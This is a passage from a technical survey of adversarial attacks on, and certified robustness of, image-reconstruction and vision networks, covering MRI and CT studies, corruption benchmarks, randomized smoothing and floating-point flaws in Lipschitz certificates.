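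The weights also carry less information in regression than in segmentation. Softmax output doesn't change when the same amount is added to all of a pixel's values, so a motion of 10 pixels right and 10 down gives the same softmax output as no motion. If the target is zero motion, that pixel gets a weight of zero although it is 14 pixels off. For colours between 0 and 1, the cosine lies between 0.67 and 1, and it equals 1 for any two shades of grey. This may be why CosPGD did no better than PGD on denoising, though it doesn't explain the gain on NAFNet. A depth map has one value per pixel, and softmax turns any single value into 1, so by the published formula untargeted CosPGD is the same as PGD on a depth network.

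CosPGD is not always stronger than PGD, even where the weights do vary. Against an adversarially trained NAFNet, five steps of PGD lowered the quality to 15.8 decibels, while five steps of CosPGD lowered it only to 17.3. With twenty steps, CosPGD was slightly stronger. A careful tester therefore runs several attacks and keeps the worst result for each image.

### Sixteen image-to-image networks

The choice of attack mattered even more in *Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a broader comparison of 16 networks for colourisation, deblurring, denoising, super-resolution (sharpening a small picture into a larger one) and translation, such as turning horses into zebras. One attack took 50 steps along the gradient of the change in output. The other, FDA, was designed to even out the activations inside the network, without using the output. FDA hardly harmed the deblurring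 network, but the gradient attack ruined its pictures. When restricted to fine patterns, the gradient attack also failed on that network, though coarse patterns did severe damage. Super-resolution networks, by contrast, were more vulnerable to fine patterns.

Choi and colleagues measure vulnerability as the PSNR of the attacked input divided by the PSNR of the attacked output, each compared with its clean version. Random noise gave values near 1 throughout. The gradient attack gave clearly larger values for every task except denoising, which fits the earlier argument that networks become steep because data are missing or weakened, not because they process images. The index needs care because it divides decibels, which are logarithmic, so two networks with the same value can enlarge the error by different amounts. An input at 30 decibels with an output at 15 scores 2, as does an input at 40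 with an output at 20, but the error grew 5.6 times in the first case and ten times in the second.

They also borrowed defences from classification: JPEG compression, random resizing, rounding colours to fewer levels, and adversarial training. They added a method from super-resolution that averages the outputs for flipped and rotated copies of the input. Every defence reduced the damage but did not remove it. JPEG compression helped most against the attack but also did the most harm to unattacked pictures. A classifier can still work with a slightly coarser input, but in an image-to-image network the lost detail is missing from the output.

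### Defences that hide the gradient

Rounding also creates a problem with the test itself. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of eight levels. A small enough change to the input then leaves the rounded picture exactly as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails, but the network behind the rounding is as sensitive to its input as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, then check the resulting attack on the real system. Random resizing hides the gradient by changing it on every run, but the attacker can average over many runs.

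An attack that takes the defence into account is called adaptive. Saberi and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as the standard for evaluating defences, and they tested their own defence for MRI against one. It needs no retraining and works on networks such as MoDL, whose last step forces the picture to agree with the recorded frequencies. An attack on such a network therefore does its damage mainly in the frequencies that the scanner skipped. The defence exploits this as follows:

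1. Reconstruct the picture from the recorded frequencies.
2. Simulate a new scan of that picture with a shifted sampling pattern, which includes frequencies that the real scan skipped.
3. Reconstruct a second picture from the simulated scan.
4. Compare the second picture's frequencies with those the scanner really recorded. After an attack they should disagree.
5. Use gradient steps to find a small correction to the input that reduces the disagreement, and repeat until it stops falling.

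The attacker in the adaptive test maximised the sum of the undefended network's error and the disagreement that remains after the defence has run. To get usable gradients, Saberi and colleagues wrote out a fixed number of the defence's correction steps as one long calculation. The table gives average quality in decibels on 75 knee images.

| Correction steps the attacker simulates | Network without defence | Network with defence |
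|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | 16.16 | 34.69 |
| 10 | 19.23 | 34.34 |
| 25 | 19.32 | 34.16 |
| 50 | 19.96 | 34.14 |
| 100 | 21.02 | 34.01 |

The loss of 0.68 decibels is small, but it depends on running the defence until it converges, which took about 100 steps. When the defence stopped after ten steps, an attacker who simulated those ten steps reduced the quality to 29.47. Reconstruction takes 6.8 minutes with the full defence and 2 to 3 seconds with an adversarially trained network.

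This is a far better test than most defences get, but neither of the attacker's two terms is the error of the corrected picture, which the last column reports. An attacker who maximised that error directly might do more harm.

Saberi and colleagues argue that an attacker can fool the defence only by making the two reconstructions agree, and that agreement means the first reconstruction was good. The two images from the kernel argument, which are 10 apart but have measurements only 0.1 apart, give a counterexample. Suppose the network recovers x′ well with every sampling pattern, and the attacker changes the measurements of x into those of x′. The first reconstruction is then x′. A simulated scan of x′ leads back to x′, and its frequencies match the recorded ones, so the defence finds nothing to correct, even though the patient's true image is x. Their theorem does not exclude this, because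 it limits the change only in the recorded frequencies.

The defence may be more useful against accidents. Electrical faults in a scanner can add isolated spikes to the recorded frequencies, which show up as a herringbone pattern in the picture. Saberi and colleagues found that a few spikes could destabilise MoDL. With the defence, average quality under such spikes was 33.2 decibels.

### Six CT methods under the same budget

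In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low Dose CT Recovery*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2023) attacked two classical methods and four networks with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 on the CT measurements. Filtered back projection is the standard linear formula for CT. One network cleans up its output with a U-Net, and another, iRadonMap, learns much of the formula itself. The other two, learned gradient descent and learned primal-dual, imitate iterative algorithms and use the scanner's physics at every step. The last column gives the largest ratio of output change to input change that the attacks found, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

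| Method | No attack (dB) | Attack (dB) | Largest ratio found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 30.37 | 25.18 | 15 |
| TV minimisation | 31.62 | 25.20 | 17 |
| Filtered back projection and U-Net | 35.47 | 18.39 | 47 |
| iRadonMap | 33.94 | 17.98 | 44 |
| Learned gradient descent | 34.55 | 21.14 | 30 |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.73 | 9.47 | 143 |

Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the classical methods are slightly more robust, but "slightly" understates the difference they measured. The attack multiplied the squared error of TV minimisation by about 4 and that of learned primal-dual, the most accurate method on clean data, by about 420. Using the scanner's physics did not by itself make a network robust, since both the most and the least robust of the four networks use it. TV minimisation is awkward to differentiate, so a weak search for attacks could account for part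 of its lead. That explanation is less likely for filtered back projection, which is a linear map with exact gradients.

The attacked U-Net's picture was badly wrong, but a simulated scan of it still matched the measurements at 35.1 decibels, down from 36.5 before the attack. Most of the damage was therefore in patterns that the scanner barely registers, as expected from the kernel argument.

The study also shows that an attack designed for one method can make another method look more robust than it is. For each method, Gandikota and colleagues computed a single perturbation, with a budget of 0.05, meant to harm every scan. The U-Net method reached 21.4 decibels under the perturbation designed for learned primal-dual, but only 5.0 under the one designed for U-Net.

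### Details that a whole-image error misses

In a further experiment they aimed the attack at one small region of the lung scan, trying to change a second network's judgement of whether the tissue there was malignant. For TV minimisation, the quality of the whole image fell by 0.4 decibels, from 32.4 to 32.0, while quality inside the region fell by 9.1 decibels. For the U-Net method, quality fell by 2.1 decibels across the whole image and 16.2 inside the region. Someone who looked only at the error of the whole image would have reported that the attack on TV minimisation had failed.

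Buğday and colleagues tested the same weakness in MRI with their false white lines. They attacked a U-Net and E2E-VarNet on fastMRI scans, changing the real part of each recorded frequency by at most 10⁻⁶. That limit is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the data. The quality of the crudest reconstruction, which sets all missing frequencies to zero, is a better guide to the size of the change. The table compares it with the quality of the network's output, each measured against the same picture without the attack.

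| Network and scans | Input (dB) | Output (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, knee, one receiver coil | 55.6 | 34.2 |
| U-Net, knee, several coils | 50.4 | 28.5 |
| U-Net, brain, several coils | 61.7 | 26.0 |
| E2E-VarNet, knee, several coils | 50.7 | 31.7 |
| E2E-VarNet, brain, several coils | 60.1 | 41.7 |

An input at 50 decibels differs from the clean one by about 0.3 per cent of the peak value, too little for anyone to see. If the only change to a dark 320 × 320 picture were a white line of 20 pixels, the output would be at 37 decibels. Most of the outputs are below that, so the attack must have disturbed more than the line. Buğday and colleagues also saw knee joints change shape in the pictures and brains acquire folds that did not exist.

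They then tested whether a hospital could detect an attack. A hospital has no clean reconstruction to compare with, but it can run TV minimisation on the same data and measure how much the two reconstructions differ. They measured this difference for attacked and unattacked scans using three standard measures: PSNR, a normalised squared error and structural similarity. The values for the two groups overlapped almost completely, so no threshold would have separated them. They did not train a network to detect the attacks, because attackers have repeatedly adapted to such detectors by including them in the search for an attack.

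The published pseudocode limits the real part of every frequency value to between 0 and 1, although actual scans contain many negative values. If the experiments did the same, some of the distortion came from this step rather than from the perturbation. The conclusion that ordinary noise could easily cause such false details also goes beyond the experiment, because the perturbations, though they look like noise, came from a deliberate search.

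None of these measures shows whether an error would deceive anyone. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices, define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or program using the output. A hallucination is impactful if it makes the device worse at its task, and benign otherwise. Streaks that a radiologist recognises as a scanner fault are errors but not hallucinations. In one of the paper's examples, a network sharpened a CT image and added two loops of bowel, which become evident only when the image is compared with a reference made from complete data.

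By this definition, the invented folds would be hallucinations, but a straight white line in the middle of a brain might not be, because a radiologist could well recognise it as a fault. What counts as plausible depends on the reader and the task, so it is hard to write into an attack or a certificate.

### Why reconstruction studies disagree

Buğday and colleagues note that their results contradict those of Genzel and colleagues, who found that networks were about as robust as TV minimisation. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the results.

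| Study | Noise added in training | What the attacker changes | Budget | Error measure | TV minimisation attacked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genzel and colleagues | Fresh noise at every step | Measurements | ℓ2, up to 2.5% of the measurements for knees and 8% for ellipses | Relative ℓ2 error | Yes |
| Gandikota and colleagues | None reported beyond the noise of low-dose scans | Measurements | ℓ∞, 0.01 | PSNR, whole image and region | Yes |
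| Buğday and colleagues | None reported (ready-made networks) | Real part of the measurements | ℓ∞, 10⁻⁶ | PSNR, squared error, structural similarity | No |
| Saberi and colleagues | None reported | Image with missing frequencies set to zero | ℓ∞, 0.01 | PSNR, structural similarity | No |

Even the budgets are hard to compare, because the ℓ2 perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget allows depends on the typical size of a measurement. If a typical CT measurement is 0.3, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 allows a perturbation of up to 3.3 per cent in the ℓ2 norm, which is more than Genzel and colleagues tried on knee scans and less than they tried on ellipses. If the typical size is 0.1, the same budget allows up to 10 per cent.

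In MRI, the choice of norm tends to depend on what the attack changes. Saberi and colleagues use ℓ∞ budgets for attacks on the image and ℓ2 budgets for attacks on the recorded frequencies. Low frequencies are much stronger than high ones, so a single limit for every frequency would be negligible for the low ones and enormous for the high ones. With several receiver coils, a scanner usually records more numbers than the image has pixels, and any change to the zero-filled image then corresponds to some change in the measurements. With one coil and skipped frequencies, this isn't true, so an attack on the image may need a change that no scan could produce.

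Noise in training most likely explains the disagreement, given how much jittering helped the MRI network of Krainovic and colleagues. The low-dose CT result suggests the natural noise in the scans may not be enough. But the CT study also used different networks, a different norm and a different kind of scanner, so we can't tell from its numbers how much of the gap jittering would close.

### Corruption tests for stereo and optical flow

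Benchmarks for stereo and optical flow often report robustness to corruptions, such as rain, blur or compression. A corruption does not depend on the network, so it resembles random noise more than an attack, but it can be much larger than any attack budget. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) applied 20 corruptions to 2,000 frames of rendered stereo video. Its noise corruptions reduce the structural similarity to the clean frame to about 0.2, while an attack with a budget of 8/255 shifts each value by at most about 3 per cent of its range. A network may therefore withstand corruptions but fail under attack, or the reverse.

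RobustSpring scores a network by the distance between its outputs for the clean and the corrupted frames, without using the true motion, so the score measures stability rather than correctness. Among nine optical flow networks, the average change ranged from 2.96 pixels for SEA-RAFT to 7.25 for PWCNet. The change also differed greatly between corruptions. For example, SEA-RAFT's output moved by 0.21 pixels when the brightness changed and by 16.73 in rain.

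Rankings can reverse between corruptions. Stereo networks estimate disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the left and right pictures, which gives the point's distance. Gaussian noise changed RAFT-Stereo's output by 20 pixels on average and LEAStereo's by 81, while rain changed them by 79 and 22. The relation between accuracy and robustness also depends on the test. Oei and colleagues found that more accurate flow networks tended to be somewhat more robust to corruptions on average, mainly because weather affected them less. Earlier work had found the opposite for attacks, which can exploit the fine detail that accurate networks rely on.

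*DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of test for disparity, using 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, and five attacks. A related benchmark, FlowBench, covers optical flow. On uncorrupted rendered scenes, all four stereo networks in DispBench had average errors of a few pixels. Adding noise to these scenes raised the errors to as much as 100 pixels. The newer transformer networks were more accurate than the older convolutional ones on clean pictures but did worse in snow, frost and fog. Results on rendered scenes did not predict results on real streets, though only two of the networks were available for both.

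A stereo network that withstood all five attacks would have survived only one kind of search, because the attacks are all variants of the same method. FGSM takes a single gradient step, BIM takes several, PGD adds a random start, and APGD adjusts the step size as it goes. The fifth attack, CosPGD, uses weights that have no effect when the output has one value per pixel, as in stereo.

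## What present certificates for images leave uncovered

A certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried, but only for a specified set of perturbations, output distance and model. For full-size images, certificates still cover only a narrow range of these.

### An ℓ2 radius on a large image

The same certified radius gives less protection on a larger image. If a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1.0 spreads evenly over n colour values, each value changes by 1/√n. The table gives this change in grey levels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The last column gives the ℓ2 radius needed to cover every perturbation within the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

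| Image | Values | Change per value at radius 1.0 (grey levels) | Radius needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 9.1 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Indoor frame for depth estimation | 921,600 | 0.27 | 30 |
| One-megapixel colour photograph | 3,000,000 | 0.15 | 54 |

On a CIFAR-10 photograph, a radius of 1.0 covers any pattern that shifts each value by up to 4.6 levels, more than half of the common attack budget. On the one-megapixel photograph, it does not even cover rounding colours to whole grey levels, which typically changes each value by about 0.29 levels and adds up to an ℓ2 norm of about 2. A sticker on a road sign is far outside the radius, since changing 50 × 50 pixels by half the colour range has norm 43. The radius does cover faint local changes, such as 14 grey levels over a patch of 10 × 10 pixels.

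Randomized smoothing needs stronger noise to certify a larger radius, and that noise can spoil the prediction. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, tested this on street scenes of 1024 × 2048 pixels. At σ = 0.5, a segmentation network working at full resolution labelled 34 per cent of pixels correctly. When the network first shrank the noisy picture to a quarter of its width and height, it labelled 82 per cent correctly, because shrinking averages out much of the noise. Both figures are for a radius of 0.34, about a thirtieth of a grey level per value. Shrinking the input to a denoiser or an MRI network would lose the fine detail that the network is supposed to recover.

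### Nine white pixels

A bound on the whole output has a similar weakness. Suppose a certificate guarantees that a 320 × 320 greyscale reconstruction, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes by at most 3 in ℓ2 norm. Spread evenly, this is 2.4 grey levels per pixel, which nobody would notice. But the certificate also allows nine pixels to change by the full range, because √9 = 3. A dark 3 × 3 square could turn white, creating a false spot three millimetres across if each pixel is a millimetre wide. Ruling out a change of 0.2 at any single pixel would require a whole-image bound below 0.2, which is fifteen times stricter.

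Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, searched for such local damage. They modified the attack that Genzel and colleagues had used on TV minimisation so that it maximises the error inside a disk with a radius of five pixels. It tries 64 positions for the disk and keeps the perturbation with the largest effect on any one pixel. On simulated scans of ellipses, the attack made TV minimisation produce isolated bright spikes. The spikes were already visible in the perturbation, but the reconstruction multiplied their height by about 9.4 when the scanner recorded 11 per cent of the frequencies, 6.0 at 17 per cent and 3.1 at 32 per cent.

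These factors are close to one divided by the recorded share because a bright pixel contributes equally to every frequency. If the scanner records a sixth of the frequencies and software sets the rest to zero, the pixel appears at a sixth of its height. TV minimisation restores it to nearly full height. The ℓ2 norm grows only by √6, or about 2.4, so a whole-image measure hides most of the effect. Alaifari and colleagues conclude that the theory behind exact recovery also explains the spikes. The attack had less effect on two neural networks at noise levels above 1 per cent, but both had been trained with jittering, which can make them lose small details.

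One remedy is to choose an output distance that measures change over small regions, such as the largest ℓ2 change in any window of 10 × 10 pixels. Center smoothing can use such a distance. A Lipschitz bound gives no extra protection to a region, because it does not rule out the whole output change falling there. Massena and colleagues certified a Lipschitz network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel, counting only the polyps' own pixels. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the certificate does not rule out the network missing up to 61 per cent of those pixels, and for a budget of 0.3, up to 87 per cent.

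### All pixels at once

Certifying each pixel separately would prevent a whole-image total from masking a large change at a single pixel. But if each pixel's certificate comes from random samples and fails with probability α, the chance that at least one of N certificates is wrong can be as high as Nα, capped at 1. A 1024 × 2048 street scene has about 2.1 million pixels, so with α = 0.001, around 2,100 of them could have false certificates, with no way to tell which.

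Fischer and colleagues solve this problem for segmentation with a method called SegCertify:

1. Segment a few noisy copies of the image and note the most common class at each pixel.
2. Segment n fresh noisy copies and count how often each pixel receives that class.
3. For each pixel, compute how likely so many votes would be if the class's true share were only τ. This is the p-value.
4. Approve pixels with very small p-values, using a limit strict enough that the chance of any wrong approval in the whole image is at most α.
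5. Leave all other pixels blank.

Every approved pixel keeps its class under any perturbation of ℓ2 norm up to σΦ⁻¹(τ). For σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this radius is 0.17.

The simplest limit for step 4 is α/N, known as the Bonferroni correction. Nearly unanimous votes can still meet this strict limit. With 100 noisy copies, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, certifying a single pixel takes 89 votes, while certifying 2.1 million pixels together takes 98 votes for each. The Holm correction is more lenient. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on until one exceeds its limit. If 78 per cent of the pixels have at least 98 votes, 97 votes are enough for the rest. A larger τ gives a larger radius but needs more copies. At τ = 0.95, even a unanimous pixel needs 419 copies.

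SegCertify leaves unstable pixels blank because a single one could otherwise invalidate the certificate for the whole image. At full resolution and a radius of 0.17, it labelled 88 per cent of pixels correctly and left 11 per cent blank. The same kind of network without protection labelled 97 per cent correctly. Certification took 93 seconds per image, compared with half a second for an ordinary prediction. The blank pixels lie mostly where two classes meet, so the outline of a pedestrian may have no guarantee even if the middle does.

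SegCertify treats each pixel as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for it, although the attacker must use the same perturbed image against every pixel. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses this constraint to certify pixels jointly. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, a joint calculation gains nothing, because no pixel's certificate covers a perturbation larger than the radius. The method therefore divides the image into cells and labels each cell using noise that is weak near that cell and strong far from it.

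Suppose that an image has two halves. To label the left half, the method adds noise with σ = 0.25 on the left and σ = 1 on the right, and it does the reverse for the right half. If the winning class receives 97.7 per cent of the votes at every pixel, the labels on the left are safe as long as

b₁/0.25² + b₂/1² < 2²,

where b₁ and b₂ are the squared ℓ2 norms of the perturbation in the left and right halves. A perturbation of norm 0.5 on the left alone is enough to break this guarantee. Breaking the guarantees for both halves takes b₁ = b₂ = 4/17, a total norm of 0.69. For a budget of 0.6, separate certificates would protect neither half, while the joint certificate guarantees that at least one half keeps all its labels.

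For real images, Schuchardt and colleagues compute the attacker's best way to divide the budget using an integer program, or a faster approximation that keeps the guarantee valid. The method helps when each output depends mainly on nearby parts of the input, as in many segmentation networks. It is also slow. Massena and colleagues cite a running time of 1,204 seconds per street scene, using 153,600 noisy copies.

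### From classes to continuous values

SegCertify's test also works for a depth map if an interval replaces the class. One batch of noisy copies gives a candidate interval for each pixel, such as 9.8 to 10.3 metres. A second batch tests whether more than a share τ of the outputs fall inside it. If so, more than half still do after any perturbation up to σΦ⁻¹(τ), so the median stays inside the interval. The corrections for testing many pixels apply unchanged. With τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, certifying a pixel whose outputs all fall inside the interval takes 68 noisy copies in a map of 307,200 pixels, compared with 25 if it were the only pixel. Pixels whose outputs scatter too widely get no certificate, and these are likely to lie at the edges of objects, where depth changes abruptly.

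Intervals for single pixels also allow every pixel of a car to move half a metre closer at the same time, if each interval is that wide. Segmentation certificates don't have this problem, because an approved label does not change.

Localized smoothing can be applied to denoising and depth estimation to the extent that each output value depends mainly on nearby input pixels. It has no obvious counterpart in MRI, because every recorded frequency contributes to every pixel, so no part of the measurements is closer to one pixel than to another.

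### One per cent, many times over

Correcting for many pixels still leaves a chance of failure for each image. If that chance is 1 per cent, a hospital that certifies 100 scans a day could have one false certificate a day on average. If the scans are independent, the probability of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63 per cent among 100 scans and above 99.99 per cent among 1,000. A false certificate means only that some perturbation within the budget may push the output beyond the stated bound, so the picture may still be right.

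Stricter limits are practical because the margin for sampling error in center smoothing depends on the logarithm of the failure probability. Keeping the total risk at 1 per cent over a million scans requires a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ for each scan, but keeping the same margin takes only four times as many samples.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so a hospital that ran the faster base network instead would have no guarantee. The certificate is also valid only if the base network behaves the same way on every run. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 afterwards. Sampling during those first million calls would certify 0 with high confidence.

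### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Lipschitz certificates avoid the sampling problem, but their proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits. Because of this rounding, a guarantee proved for exact arithmetic can be false for the program that runs the network.

Programming errors can cause the same failure. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes two bugs in an earlier certifier. One made that certifier miscalculate the Lipschitz constant for networks with small weights, so someone who supplied a network's starting weights could make fragile predictions pass as robust. The paper's own certifier computes with exact fractions, and a computer-checked proof shows that its code is correct.

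Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, nevertheless found false certificates from that certifier. The certifier's calculation was exact, but the classifiers it certified ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Murray moved inputs very close to a decision boundary and found pairs of inputs that rounding put on different sides of it. For three image classifiers, these counterexamples had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the usual radii for these classifiers, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexample.

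Murray then altered the networks by adding a million to every number in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a signal of 0.30 becomes 0.3125 when the computer adds and then subtracts a million. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33 per cent of digits correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that received a different label. Similar changes to networks for clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 produced 204 and 370 such false certificates. The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some.

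A larger Lipschitz constant would not repair the proof, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the constant L for exact arithmetic and separately bounds the rounding error over the whole ball around the input. The new certifier rejected every certificate for which there was a counterexample, and still took only milliseconds per input. It handles fully connected classifiers, but the idea also suits image outputs. If rounding moves the output by at most D anywhere in the ball, the computed output changes by at most

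Lε + 2D.

If a network was trained honestly, D should be tiny compared with a useful tolerance, and a continuous output has no decision boundary that D could push it across. The danger is greater when the network comes from someone who might have built it to mislead.

Rounding also depends on the machine. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Graphics cards may add numbers in a different order on each run, which can also change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and switch to harmful behaviour only on certain machines. All the verifiers they tested approved the networks, including verifiers that control their own rounding errors.

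### When the camera moves

Many ordinary disturbances are not small in any norm. Turning a camera just enough to shift a picture sideways by one pixel completely changes 1,000 pixels along a vertical black-and-white edge 1,000 pixels high. In colour, this change has an ℓ2 norm of 55. A ball large enough to contain it would also contain pictures with stickers, false objects and heavy noise, so no useful network could keep its output steady over the whole ball.

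In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) certify against the camera's motion itself. They assume that the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that gives the new position of every point, so the brightness of each pixel is a known function of the camera's position and angles. The method encloses this function between straight lines that an existing verifier can propagate through the network. It fits each lower line to sampled camera positions, uses the function's greatest possible slope to bound how far the brightness could fall between them, and lowers the line enough that it never rises above the true brightness.

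The guarantees are weak so far. When the camera turned sideways by up to 1 degree, the method certified 76 per cent of MNIST images, but this fell to 25 per cent at 5 degrees and none at 10. On CIFAR-10, it certified 7 per cent at 5 degrees. For a network used to tell pilots whether the runway is visible, it certified 16 per cent of images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. Durand and colleagues treat such figures as evidence that the networks are vulnerable, but the figures may partly reflect loose bounds, because the straight lines also allow pictures that no camera position could produce.

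These networks return labels, but a depth map should change when the camera moves, so its certificate would have to compare the network's new output with the old one after correcting for the movement. If the camera only rotates, the homography gives the new image for any scene. If the camera changes position, the flat-scene assumption matters, because in a furnished room nearby objects shift more than distant ones and uncover what was behind them.

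A camera-motion benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) avoids that assumption by using detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms. But its images have only 32 × 56 pixels, the camera moves only slightly along or around a single axis, and the output is one of 20 labels. Ladner and colleagues certify continuous values, but only the six numbers that describe the camera's pose.

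*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) studies a robot whose actions depend on a camera image. Its tests apply random offsets to the camera, shifting it by up to 1 millimetre along each axis and turning it by up to 1 degree about each. The guarantee is probabilistic. A guarantee calibrated on random offsets can hold for nearly all of them and still fail at a few camera positions within the limits.

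### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* mainly that a certificate does not show whether somebody has already tampered with the input. An attacked image can have a certificate too, which then guarantees that the wrong answer is stable. They also point out that an attacker can choose a different norm or rotate the picture, and that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search.

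Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had already defended limited proofs in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. If a network is certified at the image it receives, and the attacker moved that image by no more than the certified radius, the original image also lies within that radius. The network would have given the original the same answer or, in regression, an output that differs by at most the tolerance. The certificate therefore protects the user even though it cannot detect the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept this when the attacker's budget is known, so the two papers differ mainly on how often anyone can know it. On a one-megapixel photograph, an attacker has little reason to stay within a radius of 1.0.

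Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement and as a basis for certifying other changes. The work on camera motion supports them, since it bounds a few angles and distances and then uses verifiers developed for norm balls. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define when two images mean the same thing. Using a second network to judge this does not solve the problem, because an attacker may fool both networks. The same doubt applies to certificates that measure output changes with a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, because they bound a distance computed by a second network, which may not match what a radiologist sees.

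Testing cannot replace even a small certificate, which is the strongest reason to value one. A valid certificate with radius 1.0 rules out every failure within that distance, including those in narrow regions that noise tests and gradient attacks would miss. Cullen and colleagues concede that even a partial guarantee can improve security, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other safeguards. That risk comes from how people describe certificates, so a developer could reduce it by reporting the radius in grey levels per pixel, the largest change allowed in a small region, and the chance that the certificate is wrong.
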